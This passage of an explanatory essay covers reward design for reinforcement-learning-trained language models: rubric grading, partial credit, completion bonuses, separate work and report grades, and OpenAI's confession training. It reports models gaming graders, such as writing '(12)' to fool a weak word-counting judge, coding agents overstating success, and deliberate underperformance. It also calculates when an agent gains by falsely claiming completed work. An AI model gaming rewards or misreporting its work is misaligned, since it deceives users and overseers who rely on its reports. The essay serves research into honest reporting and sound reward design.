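When points are summed, a reminder to drink water can score as much as the right decision about an emergency, and it is much easier to write. Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3. Making the trained model's answers 42% shorter hardly improved their appropriateness (27.1), so length alone wasn't the problem.

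Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but none of these rewards restored it to the untrained model's level. The groups' scores are still added together, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. Putting all the criteria into a single group prevents this, but then in about two thirds of GRPO's rollout groups, every rollout received the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. Similarly, if an agent reviewing files is scored by a sum, it could make up for leaving a security hole by fixing 20 spelling mistakes.

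Groups of requirements are also harder to grade, because the grader has to detect when one is missing. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared training graders with a panel of three stronger models. In 36% of the 53,447 cases where the training grader gave credit and the whole panel disagreed, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.

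When GPT-4o-mini graded answers to medical questions, the panel rejected 39% of newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. But a better grader couldn't fix a flawed rubric. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), 90.2% of the rubric weight in this study rewarded the presence of something in the answer. A rubric-based grader preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%.

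### Does partial credit lead to more finished work?

If no rollout completes a hard task, an all-or-nothing reward gives GRPO nothing to learn from, whereas partial credit still shows which attempts got further. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tested whether partial credit helps models write programs that pass every test. They compared a reward for passing all the tests with a reward equal to the share passed. They also trained one model with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

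| Model and method | Solved in one try: all-or-nothing / partial credit | Solved in 16 tries: all-or-nothing / partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% / 40.9% | 57.6% / 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% / 40.8% | 58.8% / 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% / 44.2% | 59.1% / 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9% / 22.8% | 30.5% / 28.8% |

In the first row's experiment, partial credit sped up early learning, but the all-or-nothing reward caught up. The two versions succeeded and failed on the same training problems 97% of the time. Li and colleagues think partial credit brought no lasting improvement because the share of tests a program passes is a poor measure of how close it is to correct. A crude program that tries every possibility may pass most tests, while a sound one with a small mistake may pass few. When no program in the group is fully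 correct, partial-credit scores push the model in conflicting directions.

More elaborate forms of partial credit didn't help either. *Beyond Binary* (2026) argues that tests should carry different weights because they differ in difficulty. When Li and colleagues gave harder tests more weight, the first model solved 40.4% of problems in one try, compared with 40.6% under all-or-nothing scoring. It also solved 40.6% when they used partial credit for the first third of training and all-or-nothing scoring afterwards. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which gave credit in steps for handling larger and larger inputs, also found no improvement in the final solve rate.

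These results concern programs that count as solutions only if they pass every test. A file review is different, because 11 reviewed files are useful to the user even if the other 69 are left unreviewed. A reward can also account for dependencies between parts of a task. *WEAVE* (2026) combines the share of tests passed with credit that follows these dependencies, adds a term for solving the whole task, and deducts points for breaking something that worked before.

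Partial scores also help distinguish between kinds of failure. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents ended 124 runs before their time was up. Some had done most of the work and wrongly judged it complete, while Kimi K2.6 stopped at an average score of 0.11. An all-or-nothing score would have given both zero, even though the agents that had nearly finished needed to check their work better and Kimi K2.6 needed to keep working.

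### When does a completion bonus help?

A developer who wants to give partial credit and still get finished work can add a bonus for completing every part. Once the agent has reviewed 11 files, reviewing the remaining 69 is worth 0.86 points. A bonus of 1 point raises this to 1.86, so the agent can put more than twice as much effort into each file before stopping becomes the better choice.

The bonus works only if the agent has a reasonable chance of finishing. If it has a 99% chance of completing each of the 69 remaining files, independently of the others, it has a 50% chance of completing them all. At 95% per file, that chance is only 3%, and a 1-point bonus adds about 0.03 points on average. On such a task, the points for individual files have to provide nearly all the incentive.

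*RefineRL* (2026) uses a gentler bonus for programming, squaring the fraction of tests passed before the first failure. Squaring the fraction of files reviewed would double the value of the last file, from about 0.012 to 0.025. But it would also cut the score for an honest report of 11 files from 0.14 to 0.02, so an agent unlikely to finish would gain little by starting.

A bonus for finishing the whole task brings back the motive to lie if the grader can't verify every part. Suppose the agent has reviewed 79 files and can't open the last one. An honest report scores 0.9875. A false claim to have reviewed all 80 scores 0.975 if the grader catches it, or 1 plus the bonus if the grader misses it. Without a bonus, lying raises the agent's expected score only if the grader misses more than half of such claims. With a bonus of 1, that threshold falls to about 1.2%. A random check of five files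 would miss 94% of them.

The bonus is therefore safest when software checks every part, as a full set of tests does for a program. It is risky when a language model reads the report and decides whether "all files reviewed" is true. That requirement has 80 parts, and graders often gave credit for requirements with far fewer parts even when a part was missing.

### Separate grades for the work and the report

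The per-file score in the 80-file example mixes the share of files reviewed with the share whose status the report states correctly. A developer who records the two shares separately can choose how to combine them.

| Work and report | Work grade | Report grade | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 reviewed, 80 claimed | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 11 opened, 69 declared undone | 0.14 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.14 |
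| 11 opened, 80 claimed | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| None opened, 80 declared undone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| None opened, 80 claimed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The earlier score per file equals the sum minus 1. With a sum, an agent that does nothing and admits it earns half the maximum. This does not reward giving up, because every honest agent gets the same full report grade and opening one more file still adds 0.0125 points. With a product, an agent that has achieved nothing scores zero whether or not it admits failure, so it has no reason to be honest. The sum is therefore better, though the work grade must be large enough to outweigh any penalty for effort.

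An agent's report contains more than a list of finished parts. Yang and colleagues classified 339 disputed claims by coding agents, and 69.3% overstated success. Others misdescribed what the agent had observed, cited evidence that didn't support the point, or gave a faulty technical explanation. One agent did change a database program, but wrongly stated that its changes ensured the necessary tables would exist. A grader that checked only whether the agent had edited the file would have accepted this report.

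Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the work. On 419 reports, its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93.06%, about 13 percentage points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. A tool like this could supply the report grade, but a model trained against it might learn which false claims the tool overlooks.

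Asking a model for a second report may achieve little if the report's honesty isn't rewarded. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) prompted a model to fill in a structured record along with its answer, and found that the record mirrored the answer's prose. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, by contrast, separate fields for status and evidence nearly eliminated false reports of success, so the format's effect seems to depend on the task and the instructions.

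### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the best-known attempt to train the second report. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult decisions. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

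OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and invented facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all its answers. The share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed therefore depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of its answers, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

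In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. The task was to write sentences with a specified number of words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge accepted more and more wrong answers. Yet the confessions became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

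*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the same weak judge could reward cheating on a task but honesty in the confession that follows. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick, so the trick has the higher expected reward. Denying the trick in the confession might also succeed half the time. But a model that admits the trick can point to evidence of how it cheated, and if the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

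This argument is strongest when the model can point to something specific it did. A judge can quickly confirm "I opened only 11 files" from the log. A confession that nothing went wrong may be as hard to check as the original work, so a model that learned which denials the judge accepts could earn reward from them. A model also can't admit a mistake it hasn't noticed. VentureBeat gives the example of an invented fact that the model treats as true, and OpenAI found that most failed confessions came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead.

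The follow-up by Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say outright that it had failed to follow an instruction, where before it might have said it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. Results appeared to get worse on one test that gave the model a reason to underperform deliberately. In most of those cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't state its motive.

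### Did honest reports reduce effort?

OpenAI trained a control model the same way but without confessions. Its announcement and the follow-up give no figures for how much work either model did or how many tasks each completed, so they don't show whether confessing made the model less persistent.

OpenAI's design gives some protection against the judge's errors, because it applies the confession's reward only to the text of the confession. If a developer trained the whole rollout on the sum of both grades, those errors could weaken the incentive to succeed. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of honest admissions of failure but only 80% of honest claims of success, because success is harder to verify. On average, the report would then score 0.15 points less after a success than after an admitted failure, so succeeding would raise the total by only 0.85 points instead of 1. With an effort penalty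 of 0.1, trying would be worthwhile only if the chance of success was above about 12%, instead of 10%. If the developer gave the report seven times as much weight as the work, an admitted failure would score higher than a success.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that even when the rewards are separate, confession training changes the same parameters that the model uses for its ordinary work, so it could in theory make that work worse. The paper proposes training an adapter to do the honest reporting instead. An adapter is a small set of additional parameters, and this one is switched off while the model does its task, so training it can't affect the task.

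Confessions also don't make a model finish its work. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions reveal misbehaviour after the fact and don't prevent it. In the 80-file case, the user would learn from a perfect confession that 69 files remained unopened, but getting the agent to open them would still depend on the reward for the work.
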